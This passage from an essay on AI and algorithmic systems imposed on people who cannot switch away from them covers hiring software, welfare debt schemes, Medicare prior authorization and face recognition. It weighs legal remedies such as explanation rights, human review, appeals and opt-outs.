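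This gives little reassurance about a system that somebody builds to shelter users from opposing arguments. The experiment also mostly involved decisions that few people build an identity around. Longer use may have effects that a single session misses. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used a neutral one. The difference is small, and the first group spent no less time with others, so there was no sign of withdrawal.

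Separation can also affect outsiders. Suppose every assistant in one community advises against the measles vaccine. The parents there are content, but a baby next door who is too young for the vaccine faces a greater risk of infection. The baby's parents don't use those assistants, so they can't respond by leaving them. They can try to persuade their neighbours, but that is much harder if the neighbours' assistants are built to deflect outside arguments.

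The liberal reply is weakest for children, because their parents make the choice for them and, as in Okin's objection, they may grow up unprepared to leave. But parents have long chosen their children's schools and religion, and a state that stopped them would have to enforce its own idea of a good upbringing. A more modest rule would let parents choose the system but guarantee the child regular contact with a source of information the parents do not control. Committed separatists would still object, because they want to prevent outside contact.

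### If every user were content

The earlier test was whether a complaint would remain if the person making it could switch freely to a system that suited them. For harm to other people, the test is whether the complaint would remain if every user were content. The father's complaint about a forged signature would remain even though the brother is delighted with his new chatbot. A worker who loses income when other companies' agents cause a common loss would also still have a complaint, even if every owner is satisfied with their agent. To answer complaints like these, a provider has to justify the effect on other people or stop causing it.

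Some complaints pass the test but deserve less weight. A might object that other families get advice that accepts assisted dying, and would still object however content those families were. But A loses nothing when a stranger gets advice that A disapproves of. To deserve full weight, a complaint that passes the test must also be about something that the person loses and has a claim to keep.

It also misses some serious complaints. A young person who grew up with a single system may be content with it because it left out everything that might have made them want another. Their contentment counts for little until they have had a real chance to compare it with others.

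## People subject to AI systems they never chose

Many people live with AI systems that somebody else chose. Parents choose a child's AI tutor, employers choose the software that sorts job applicants, and insurers choose the software that reviews treatments. The argument that misalignment is tolerable because people can switch systems fails most clearly for applicants and patients, since only the buyer can switch. Competition between vendors makes systems fit what the buyer wants, which may be quite different from what they want.

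### An employer and two screening tools

Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people, half of them over 40, apply to a company that plans to interview 100. Two vendors sell software that picks the 100. One tests its tool for age bias. The other skips the tests and charges 2% less, but its tool favours younger applicants.

| | Fairer tool | Cheaper tool |
|---|---|---|
| Price per year | €50,000 | €49,000 |
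| Interviews for the 500 applicants over 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Interviews for the 500 younger applicants | 50 | 70 |
| Qualified people the employer interviews | 100 | 100 |

The employer gets 100 good interviewees with either tool, so it has a commercial reason to buy the cheaper one. The employer saves €1,000, and older applicants lose 20 interviews. They could cover the price difference for €2 each, but they take no part in the sale, and people should not have to pay to avoid age bias.

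More vendors would not help the people subject to the system, since each vendor can win the sale by cutting whatever the employer does not value. The theorem about rival providers has the same limit, because its guarantee covers only whoever picks the system.

The employer might still buy the fairer tool. Its managers may care about fairness, and a 1% chance of losing a €200,000 discrimination case would cost it €2,000 on average, twice what it saves. The applicants' freedom to leave matters less. If everyone over 40 found out about the tool and stayed away, the employer would still have five applicants for each interview. Their exit would pressure the employer only if staff were scarce and applicants knew which tool it used.

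### Applying elsewhere and meeting the same software

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. HR Dive reports that the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a machine had made them. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination based on age, race and disability.

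*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one disputed feature that compares an application with the job posting and shows the employer a rating of the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers, but not applicants, can turn the feature on or off. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools draw on pymetrics, the vendor that reuses an applicant's game results when they apply for other jobs.

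In that order, Judge Rita Lin provisionally let people over 40 join the age claim as a group. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period at issue. Lin treated the alleged injury as having to compete on unequal terms, and did not ask whether each person would otherwise have got a job. In the example of the two tools, the employer holds 100 interviews whichever tool it buys, but older applicants can still object that they have to compete for those interviews on unequal terms.

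In March 2026, according to HR Dive, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination law does not cover job applicants. On 22 June she ruled that people outside California can use that state's anti-discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools there. She also allowed a claim from an applicant, a cancer survivor with asthma, who says the software penalised patterns typical of medical leave and recovery. She dismissed a claim about Workday's own hiring. She also dismissed a claim concerning Asian American applicants on procedural grounds (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

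No court has yet found that the software discriminates. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported in September that applicants wanted to sue as a class. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to refuse, and to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the group. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

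Workday's comparison makes a long run of rejections weaker evidence that the tool is biased, because these applicants also did badly with employers that had the features turned off. But it does not compare interview rates. If employers using the features interviewed 1% of older applicants and the others interviewed 3%, almost every applicant would report getting no interview from either group.

The comparison also suggests a different reason why exit fails. If about 500 of these 600 employers had the features off, applicants had alternatives but could not identify them. Avoiding AI screening altogether would be harder, because more than 80% of American employers use some form of it, according to a Reuters report that Sellers cites.

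### Claiming benefits from the only state

Someone who needs a state benefit can claim it from only one state, whereas a rejected job applicant can at least try another employer. Two scandals show what can happen when people have no alternative, although one of them involved only simple division.

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for welfare overpayments. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The average is A$500 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight of unemployment. If each dollar above A$100 reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the scheme produces a false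 debt of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over the 13 fortnights. People then had to disprove such debts, often with payslips that were years old.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". When a federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, he put the debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion at least.

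In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority's repayment rules caused much of the harm. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove that it had paid €500 of its own share might have to repay the whole €10,000.

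*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary inquiry report published in December 2020, found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. Replacing the software with a fairer model would have solved only part of the problem, because it would have changed which families the officials checked but not the repayment rule.

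The claimants could exit only by giving up the benefit. In a market, a provider loses money when a customer leaves, while the government saves A$13,000 a year when someone stops claiming A$500 a fortnight. Departures can therefore make a bad system look like a success.

### Patients who would have to change their insurance

Doctors in traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, rarely needed permission before treating a patient. In January 2026, a pilot called WISeR began to require it in six states for some services, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six private companies, one per state, review the requests, and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, encourages them to use AI.

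Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* explains that neither doctors nor patients can opt out. A doctor may skip the prior authorization request, but then faces a detailed review of the claim after treatment. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that patients keep "the freedom to seek care" from the provider they prefer, but other doctors in the same state face the same rules. A patient who wants to avoid WISeR must travel, move or switch to a private Medicare plan. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* notes that private plans already use AI in their reviews. Anyone who later returns to traditional Medicare may also have trouble buying supplementary insurance.

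CMS pays the companies a percentage of the value of the requests they deny. Suppose a company gets 10% and wrongly denies a $1,000 treatment. It keeps $100 unless somebody gets the denial overturned. If one in ten wrong denials is overturned, each earns the company $90 on average, before costs, while an approval earns nothing. CMS would have to fine the company $900 for each overturned denial to cancel the gain.

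The pilot has safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and companies with poor quality scores are paid less. According to CMS, a company gets no payment for a denial that a patient or doctor successfully appeals, and may have to return money already received. It also bears the cost of processing repeated requests, which gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. But the appeals rule doesn't address wrong denials that nobody appeals, and the patients who give up may be the sickest.

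The start was chaotic. In letters Hanson describes, CMS told the New Jersey company in February that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. CMS also questioned the pattern of denials in Washington State, where 16 hospitals said in an April survey that procedures once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approval. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed launch.

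The digital-rights group EFF obtained the letters by suing CMS. Cohen (2026) writes for EFF, in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, that an earlier release of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and denials and contains reports of harm to patients. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous". The letters themselves do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

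The first measured results come from a comparison with states outside the pilot. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months patients received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The gap narrowed in the second three months. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. They also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of extra paperwork, because their comparison covers the whole approval process.

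### Systems that come with a job or a school

People who are assigned an AI system can leave it only by leaving the organization that assigned it. If changing jobs costs a worker $6,000 in lost pay and effort, and the worker looks a year ahead, an employer can impose a loss of up to $500 a month before quitting becomes worthwhile. That is far more than a chatbot provider can impose on a user. The system's vendor is under even less pressure than the employer, because the employer normally keeps the software when one worker quits.

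Workers can also be judged by systems they didn't choose. Houston's school district once evaluated teachers partly by scores from a statistical model that a private company kept secret. In 2017 a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. They could have looked for work in another district, but leaving would have meant giving up their jobs over scores that might have been wrong.

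Pupils usually have less choice than workers. When the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades, and about 39% came out lower than teachers had proposed. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so an excellent pupil at a weak school could do badly. No pupil could ask for another model, but protests made the government abandon the grades within four days. The protests worked unusually well because so many families received bad news on the same morning, whereas job applicants are rejected one at a time and seldom know who else a tool has rejected.

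### Faces in a crowd

People in public places may have no relationship with the buyer. Police in South Wales may have scanned about 500,000 faces in some 50 operations in 2017 and 2018. Ed Bridges, who challenged the police in court, said the cameras had captured his face while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff. To be sure of avoiding the system, he would have had to stay out of the city centre. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

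Even an accurate system can flag many people who are not suspects. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, ten of them are on a watchlist, and the software recognises nine of the ten. If it gives a false alert for one in every 1,000 others, police will receive about 100 false alerts and nine correct ones. The force might reasonably accept that, but the roughly 100 people whom officers might stop by mistake have no part in the decision.

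Customers can avoid a shop's AI system only if they know about it and can shop elsewhere. The US Federal Trade Commission said in 2023 that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores without telling customers. Staff followed, searched or accused people because of false matches. Customers who did not know about the system could not choose another pharmacy to avoid it, and a warning at the door would help little in a town with only one pharmacy.

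### "They chose the employer, the insurer or the country"

A defender of the switching argument can reply that these people did choose, though indirectly. Nobody forces a worker to join a particular firm, and a patient can pick an insurance plan. By accepting the job or the plan, they accept the software that comes with it.

This defence succeeds when the person knew about the system, could have had a similar job or plan without it, and would not have lost much by refusing. A programmer with three good offers who joins a firm that openly requires a certain coding assistant has little reason to complain that the assistant is annoying. Even then, the programmer accepted only what they could have expected, so their choice does not excuse an employer who later uses the assistant's records to decide whom to dismiss.

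Most of the cases above fail these conditions. Job applicants have not yet joined anything and cannot see which features an employer has turned on. Many Medicare patients enrolled years before WISeR existed, so they are like Nozick's settled residents when a community changes its rules. The defence is weakest when people would have to leave a country. Hume's reply about the peasant who cannot afford to emigrate applies even more strongly to someone whose benefits have just stopped.

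Staying shows only that the person prefers the whole package to leaving, as it does with a chatbot. A worker may put up with bad scheduling software because the job pays well.

### "The buyer acts on their behalf"

A buyer can choose well for the people a system affects. A doctor who picks a diagnostic model for her patients wants them to recover, knows more about models than they do, and may lose patients or her licence if she chooses badly. A trade union that negotiates over scheduling software can represent workers better than each worker could alone. The defence succeeds in such cases because the buyer's interests match those of the people affected, or because those people can hold the buyer to account.

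The employer with the two screening tools never acted for the applicants, since its aim was to fill posts cheaply. CMS is a harder case because it acts for both patients and taxpayers. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) criticises WISeR but explains the reason for it. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which tempts them to provide too many. Denying a useless injection serves both the taxpayer and the patient, but denying a necessary one may save the taxpayer money while harming the patient. The company that makes the decision earns a share of the savings in both cases.

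Voters can in principle correct a government that represents patients badly. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR, while a House committee approved a ban on funding it. The pilot's current funding runs out on 11 December 2026, so Congress has another chance to stop it. But voting protects small groups poorly. Suppose a system that issues false debts saves 10,000 taxpayers €1 each and costs two claimants €5,000 each. The total gains and losses are equal, but if everyone voted in their own financial interest, the system would be approved by 10,000 votes to two.

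Hodel and Kotut propose a way to make a buyer accountable to the people affected. In their classroom example, the teacher must explain what a language model will do and get the approval of parents and school administrators before using it. They suggest an approval score equal to the share of affected people who approve. If the parents of 27 out of 30 pupils agree, the score among families is 0.9, but the other three families would still have an objection. The model provider's choices also affect the teacher, so Hodel and Kotut would let the teacher complain to the provider if its description of the model proved false.

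This could work for 30 families who all know the teacher. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and most of the people the software will affect have not yet applied. A representative body of applicants could approve the tools on their behalf, but somebody would have to choose its members.

### "The human process was worse"

Human decisions are often biased, inconsistent and slow. When researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to large American firms, applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back. A screening tool that removed this gap would help people with such names even if none of them had chosen it.

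In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have helped New York judges decide who should wait for trial in jail. In their simulations, it cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without increasing crime. If a real system did as well, most defendants would see being barred from switching algorithms as a minor drawback.

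The defence needs evidence about the people the system affects, and an average can hide harm to some of them. Suppose judges wrongly jailed 100 people and an algorithm would have wrongly jailed 60, including 20 whom the judges released. Switching to the algorithm is probably worthwhile. But the 20 could still ask why the court did not add a human check that might have caught their cases, because a system can improve on the old process and still be worse than it could reasonably be.

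An agency that compares only error rates may count automation as progress even when it harms more people, because the automated system can handle many more cases. Australia's welfare agency pursued about 20,000 income discrepancies a year before it automated the process, and at the peak of Robodebt it sent out about that many notices a week. If staff had been wrong in 10% of cases, they would have harmed 2,000 people a year. An automated system that was wrong in only 5% of cases would harm 52,000 people a year at Robodebt's peak volume.

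WISeR is unusual because in most cases it replaced no earlier review. The relevant comparison is with doctors who decided for themselves and sometimes had a financial reason to treat. The defence will succeed if the missing injections would have been mostly useless and the delays disappear, but the present data are not enough to establish either.

### Authority without consent

Political philosophers disagree about whether anyone has the right to impose an AI system on others solely because it makes better decisions than the people it replaced.

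Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority does not always need consent. On his account, someone normally has authority over you if following their directives would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than relying on your own judgement would. A doctor who catches more sepsis by following a model's alerts has a reason of this kind to follow them. WISeR's reviewers might have such authority over doctors if they applied Medicare's rules more accurately than doctors do. Raz's account is harder to apply to Mobley, because the software is meant to help employers choose among applicants and does not help him act on his own reasons.

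In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing best does not entitle someone to be in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On this view, even a perfectly accurate model of A-level grades would have needed approval through a procedure that pupils and parents could reasonably accept. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) argues that the legitimacy of public decisions depends partly on people being able to understand and take part in them, so an opaque algorithm can undermine that legitimacy even while it improves results.

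Requiring consent from everyone a system affects would go too far. Drivers don't each approve the traffic lights, and under such a rule someone committing benefit fraud could veto any system that detects it. Seth Lazar's *Power and AI* (2022) proposes a weaker requirement, that those who use AI to govern others must be able to justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they are the right ones to do so.

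WISeR raises the last of these questions. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, a decision by Congress's watchdog agency, concludes that the notice launching the pilot substantially affects the rights and obligations of patients and providers, so CMS had to submit it to Congress. Hanson reports that CMS had not done so before the pilot began. According to Hanson, GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. By Lazar's standard, this transfer would need justifying even if the companies denied only unnecessary treatments.

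## What is owed to people who cannot leave

When users can leave, the risk of losing them limits how badly a provider can treat them. Benefits claimants and job applicants lack this protection, because the agency or employer usually loses nothing when they give up. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed other protections, including a right to have a human make the decision and a say in whether the system is introduced at all. Most of these help only people who know about them and make the effort to use them.

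### Asking for a human decision

The closest substitute for exit is a right to refuse an automated decision without giving up the loan, job or benefit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

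An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

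By the same reasoning, a company like Workday could be making automated decisions in Europe if employers rely heavily on its ratings. But the court did not define how heavily they must rely on them, so organisations can still argue that their staff really decide. The right also does little for someone if a human reviews the same score and agrees with it.

### Getting an explanation

People who can't leave can use an explanation to correct a mistake, do better next time or prepare an appeal. In February 2025 the same court ruled on what explanation the GDPR requires, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, so a mathematical formula alone is not enough. Telling them how different data would have changed the result may be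 enough.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a human bases on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit and public benefits. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

It is unclear whether this right already applies. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a July amendment postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) sets out. Under the amended *Article 113*, the postponement covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a rejected applicant could argue that it has applied since August. The employer could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the definition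 applies. Even if the applicant wins, the explanation may lack detail, because the duties to document and log how these systems work have not started. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply, although the people they make decisions about are among the least able to go elsewhere.

An explanation of one decision also can't reveal a pattern. A woman of 55 may learn that a screening tool gave little weight to her early career. To find out whether the tool favours younger people, she would need interview rates by age for everyone who applied.

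### New rights in Colorado and California

On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act, which had never come into force. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, if a system's output materially influences them. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation that made it has 30 days to explain in plain language what the system did. The person can then have wrong facts corrected and ask for a human to reconsider.

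The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can correct a file that shows two years' experience instead of twelve, but not an unfair rating based on an accurate file. Correction would also have done little for Australians with false Robodebt debts if their recorded annual incomes were right, because the fault was in how the scheme spread those incomes over the year. People with such complaints need the human review, but an organisation owes them this only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with a million applicants may say that reviewing their complaints isn't commercially reasonable.

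Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the January date. California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027 and require a business to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

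| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Made by a machine alone, including scores that others rely on heavily | A human decision, or at least human intervention, unless another law authorises the automated decision | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a high-risk system, even if a human decides | An explanation | August 2026 or December 2027 (disputable) |
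| California's rules | Made without real human involvement | Information, and an opt-out or a human appeal | January 2027 |
| Colorado's law | Materially influenced by a system | An explanation, correction of facts, and sometimes human review | January 2027 |

Both American laws leave large gaps. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California exempts most small businesses. It also removes the rights to opt out and to appeal when a tool only assesses whether someone can do a job or a course, provided the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant would therefore have to challenge the tool to find out whether they had a right to appeal the decision. Colorado exempts much of health care and insurance, and the privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the most likely users of such systems do not have to meet the requirements.

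People in Colorado also cannot sue over violations of the new rights. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

### How many mistakes appeals correct

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 10% are wrong. If 5% of the people it wrongs appeal and 80% of them succeed, the agency corrects 40 of its 1,000 mistakes. More generally, if *a* is the share of wronged people who appeal and *s* is the share of those appeals that succeed, the fraction of mistakes left uncorrected is 1 − *a* × *s*. The table changes one number at a time.

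| | Mistakes made | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| Every appeal succeeds | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| The system makes half as many mistakes | 500 | 20 | 480 |
| Appeals reveal a fault behind 600 mistakes, and the agency reopens all 600 cases | 1,000 | 616 | 384 |

A fairer appeal panel makes almost no difference here because so few people reach it. For appeals alone to reduce the mistakes to 480, 65% of the people wronged would have to appeal. Appeals achieve far more when an agency treats each successful one as evidence about similar cases, including those of people who never complained.

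The invented figures are close to real ones. According to the health research organisation KFF, private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. In the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act, people appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims that year, and insurers reversed 44% of the decisions they reconsidered. With so few appeals, an insurer can't assume that people who don't appeal accept its decisions. But these figures don't show that most refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because a doctor supplies a missing document.

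### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Opting out and appealing both depend on a human who will disagree with the machine when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

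Officials can be just as deferential to software. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Critics put this down partly to lack of time and fear of supervisors.

Reviewers are better at spotting a system's errors when they have evidence besides its output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the software to miscalculate some risk scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could check it against the caller's account and other records.

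Colorado's definition of meaningful human review sets similar conditions. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The attorney general's draft rules further emphasize the reviewer's independence, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026).

Such reviews take time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each one would take 75,000 hours, or about 250 full-time staff for the two months. If only 5% of people asked for a review, 12 or 13 staff could do the work.

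Checking every decision can also introduce mistakes. Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 of the agency's decisions, correct 30% of the 1,000 wrong ones and mistakenly reverse 5% of the 9,000 right ones. They fix 300 mistakes and make 450 new ones. This is a realistic danger, because *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a review of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Appeals avoid much of this problem because reviewers see only the decisions that somebody has a reason to contest.

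### When the best advocates leave

Opt-outs and private alternatives can also weaken the protection of people who don't use them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman describes Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained most effectively, were the first to move their goods to the road. Their departure put little pressure on the railway to improve, because state support let it survive the lost income. Hirschman saw the same risk in public schools when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones.

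A public clinic might use AI to decide which of its 1,000 patients see a specialist first. Suppose the system has a fault, and managers will investigate if they receive 30 complaints. Fifty patients would complain if they had to stay, but if 40 of them can afford to leave for a private clinic, only ten complaints arrive and the fault remains for everybody else. The public clinic may even welcome the shorter queue. A business that lost €500 with each departure would lose €20,000 when those 40 people left, which might be enough to make its managers investigate.

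Hirschman argues that a credible threat to leave usually strengthens people's complaints, because an organisation can ignore complaints from people who have no choice. The threat works best when people can leave but have some reason to stay and argue first, which Hirschman calls loyalty. It also helps if some customers stay for a while, since an organisation that loses everybody at once has no time to improve.

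Hirschman later found a case in which departures led to protest. For decades, emigration to the West had removed potential opponents from East Germany, and the government had expelled some critics. In 1989 so many people left, so visibly, that others realised how widespread the discontent was and began to demonstrate. In a 1993 essay, Hirschman concluded that exit and voice had worked together in 1989 and helped to bring down the state.

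An organisation that lets people opt out of an AI system can help those who cannot leave by publishing how many people opt out and why. If 40 patients leave a clinic over the same fault in its AI system, the remaining patients may have no way of knowing unless there is a public record, which would give them grounds to complain.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* argues that those who run a system should keep both exit and voice possible. For exit, it asks whether leaving carries any risk and what happens to a person's data afterwards. For voice, it asks whether people have a clear way to make proposals, and whether anyone tests those proposals and reports back. One of its examples is letting vulnerable groups opt out of face recognition in a public place. This may be difficult, because a camera may have to scan people's faces to recognise which ones it should ignore.

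### Asking people before the system starts

Hodel and Kotut propose an approval process that would give people a say before they suffer a bad decision, whereas appeals begin afterwards. An organisation would first publish a statement of the system's purpose, data, risks and values. People would be paid for the time they need to understand it, and their approval would expire after a set period. They could file a complaint if a system affected them without their approval or in a way they had not approved.

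If people refuse, the organisation can change the system or apply it to fewer or different people. Hodel and Kotut would not treat every objection as grounds for a complaint. A political or aesthetic disagreement might not be enough, but evidence that a language model systematically ignores a minority's dialect would be. By that standard, A's disagreement with a chatbot's advice about assisted dying might not justify a complaint, though A could still withhold approval.

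The cost depends on how many people have to take part. If people are paid €20 an hour and take half an hour to read the statement, asking 30 families costs €300, while asking a million job applicants costs €10 million. A panel of 200 people who each spend three hours would cost €12,000. The panel could study the system more carefully than most applicants would, and its members could be a random sample of the people affected. But the other applicants would not have approved anything, and a small minority might have one or two members on the panel, or none.

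Approval also means little if refusing it changes nothing. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* therefore argues that developers should keep open the option of not building a system if dissent persists. This option is most realistic early on, because acting on a panel's refusal is expensive once an agency has signed a contract and dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

### A stricter standard for the system

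A regulator can also require the system itself to be better, which protects people who never appeal and may not know the system exists. In the table of appeals, halving the error rate leaves 470 fewer mistakes than perfecting the appeal panel does. Since people can't escape a system that treats them badly, the standard has to hold for each group, not just on average. For example, a hiring tool would have to show similar results for equally qualified applicants over and under 40 before any employer could buy it.

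Writing such standards takes time. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems are the most ambitious attempt, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late and national authorities had not set up the bodies to check compliance. Until December 2027, people these systems affect will have to rely mainly on older laws, such as those against discrimination.

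A limit on errors also doesn't settle disagreements about values. Suppose the hospital treating A's father requires families to talk to an AI adviser before it considers a request for an assisted death. A could ignore a commercial chatbot that assumed such a death was acceptable, but can't ignore this adviser. The hospital should therefore hold it to a stricter standard and have it explain the legal options without pressing any of them. Even a list of options reflects someone's judgement about what to include, so the hospital should let A talk to a member of staff instead.

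### Who should pay for the alternative

Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 cases a year, and each costs €2 by machine or €40 by hand. If 5% of claimants ask for a human decision, the total cost rises from €20,000 to €39,000. The agency could charge each of those 500 people the extra €38, but then those with the least money would have the least protection, and many may be claiming benefits because they have no money.

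The organisation that chose the system should normally pay for opt-outs. In this example, automation saves the agency €380,000 a year, and the opt-outs cost €19,000 of that. Fewer people will want to opt out if the agency buys a better system, and paying for each opt-out gives it more reason to do so. A fee is easier to defend when the service isn't essential and the person just prefers dealing with a human, as when a bank charges for paper statements.

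The vendor should pay for the faults it causes. Colorado's law divides responsibility for unlawful discrimination between vendors and their customers according to fault, and voids contract terms that would shift one party's share to the other. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. That is reasonable for a small charity, which the law also covers, but the people affected would wait another year for these rights.

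Opt-outs can also harm other people. Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers choose a human decision because they expect the model to score them badly, and the human approves ten bad loans that the model would have refused. If the lender loses €5,000 on each of those loans, it has to recover €50,000, or €50 from every borrower. If one group opts out more than others, the lender also collects less data on how well the model works for that group, so it may serve the group's remaining members less well.

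The objection is strongest for fraud checks, since people with something to hide have the most reason to opt out. Colorado excludes fraud-prevention technology from its new rights altogether. But that could also deny those rights to honest people who are wrongly flagged, like many of the families in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. An appeal suits these cases better than an opt-out, because everyone still goes through the check, and anyone wrongly flagged can reach a person with the power to overturn the result.
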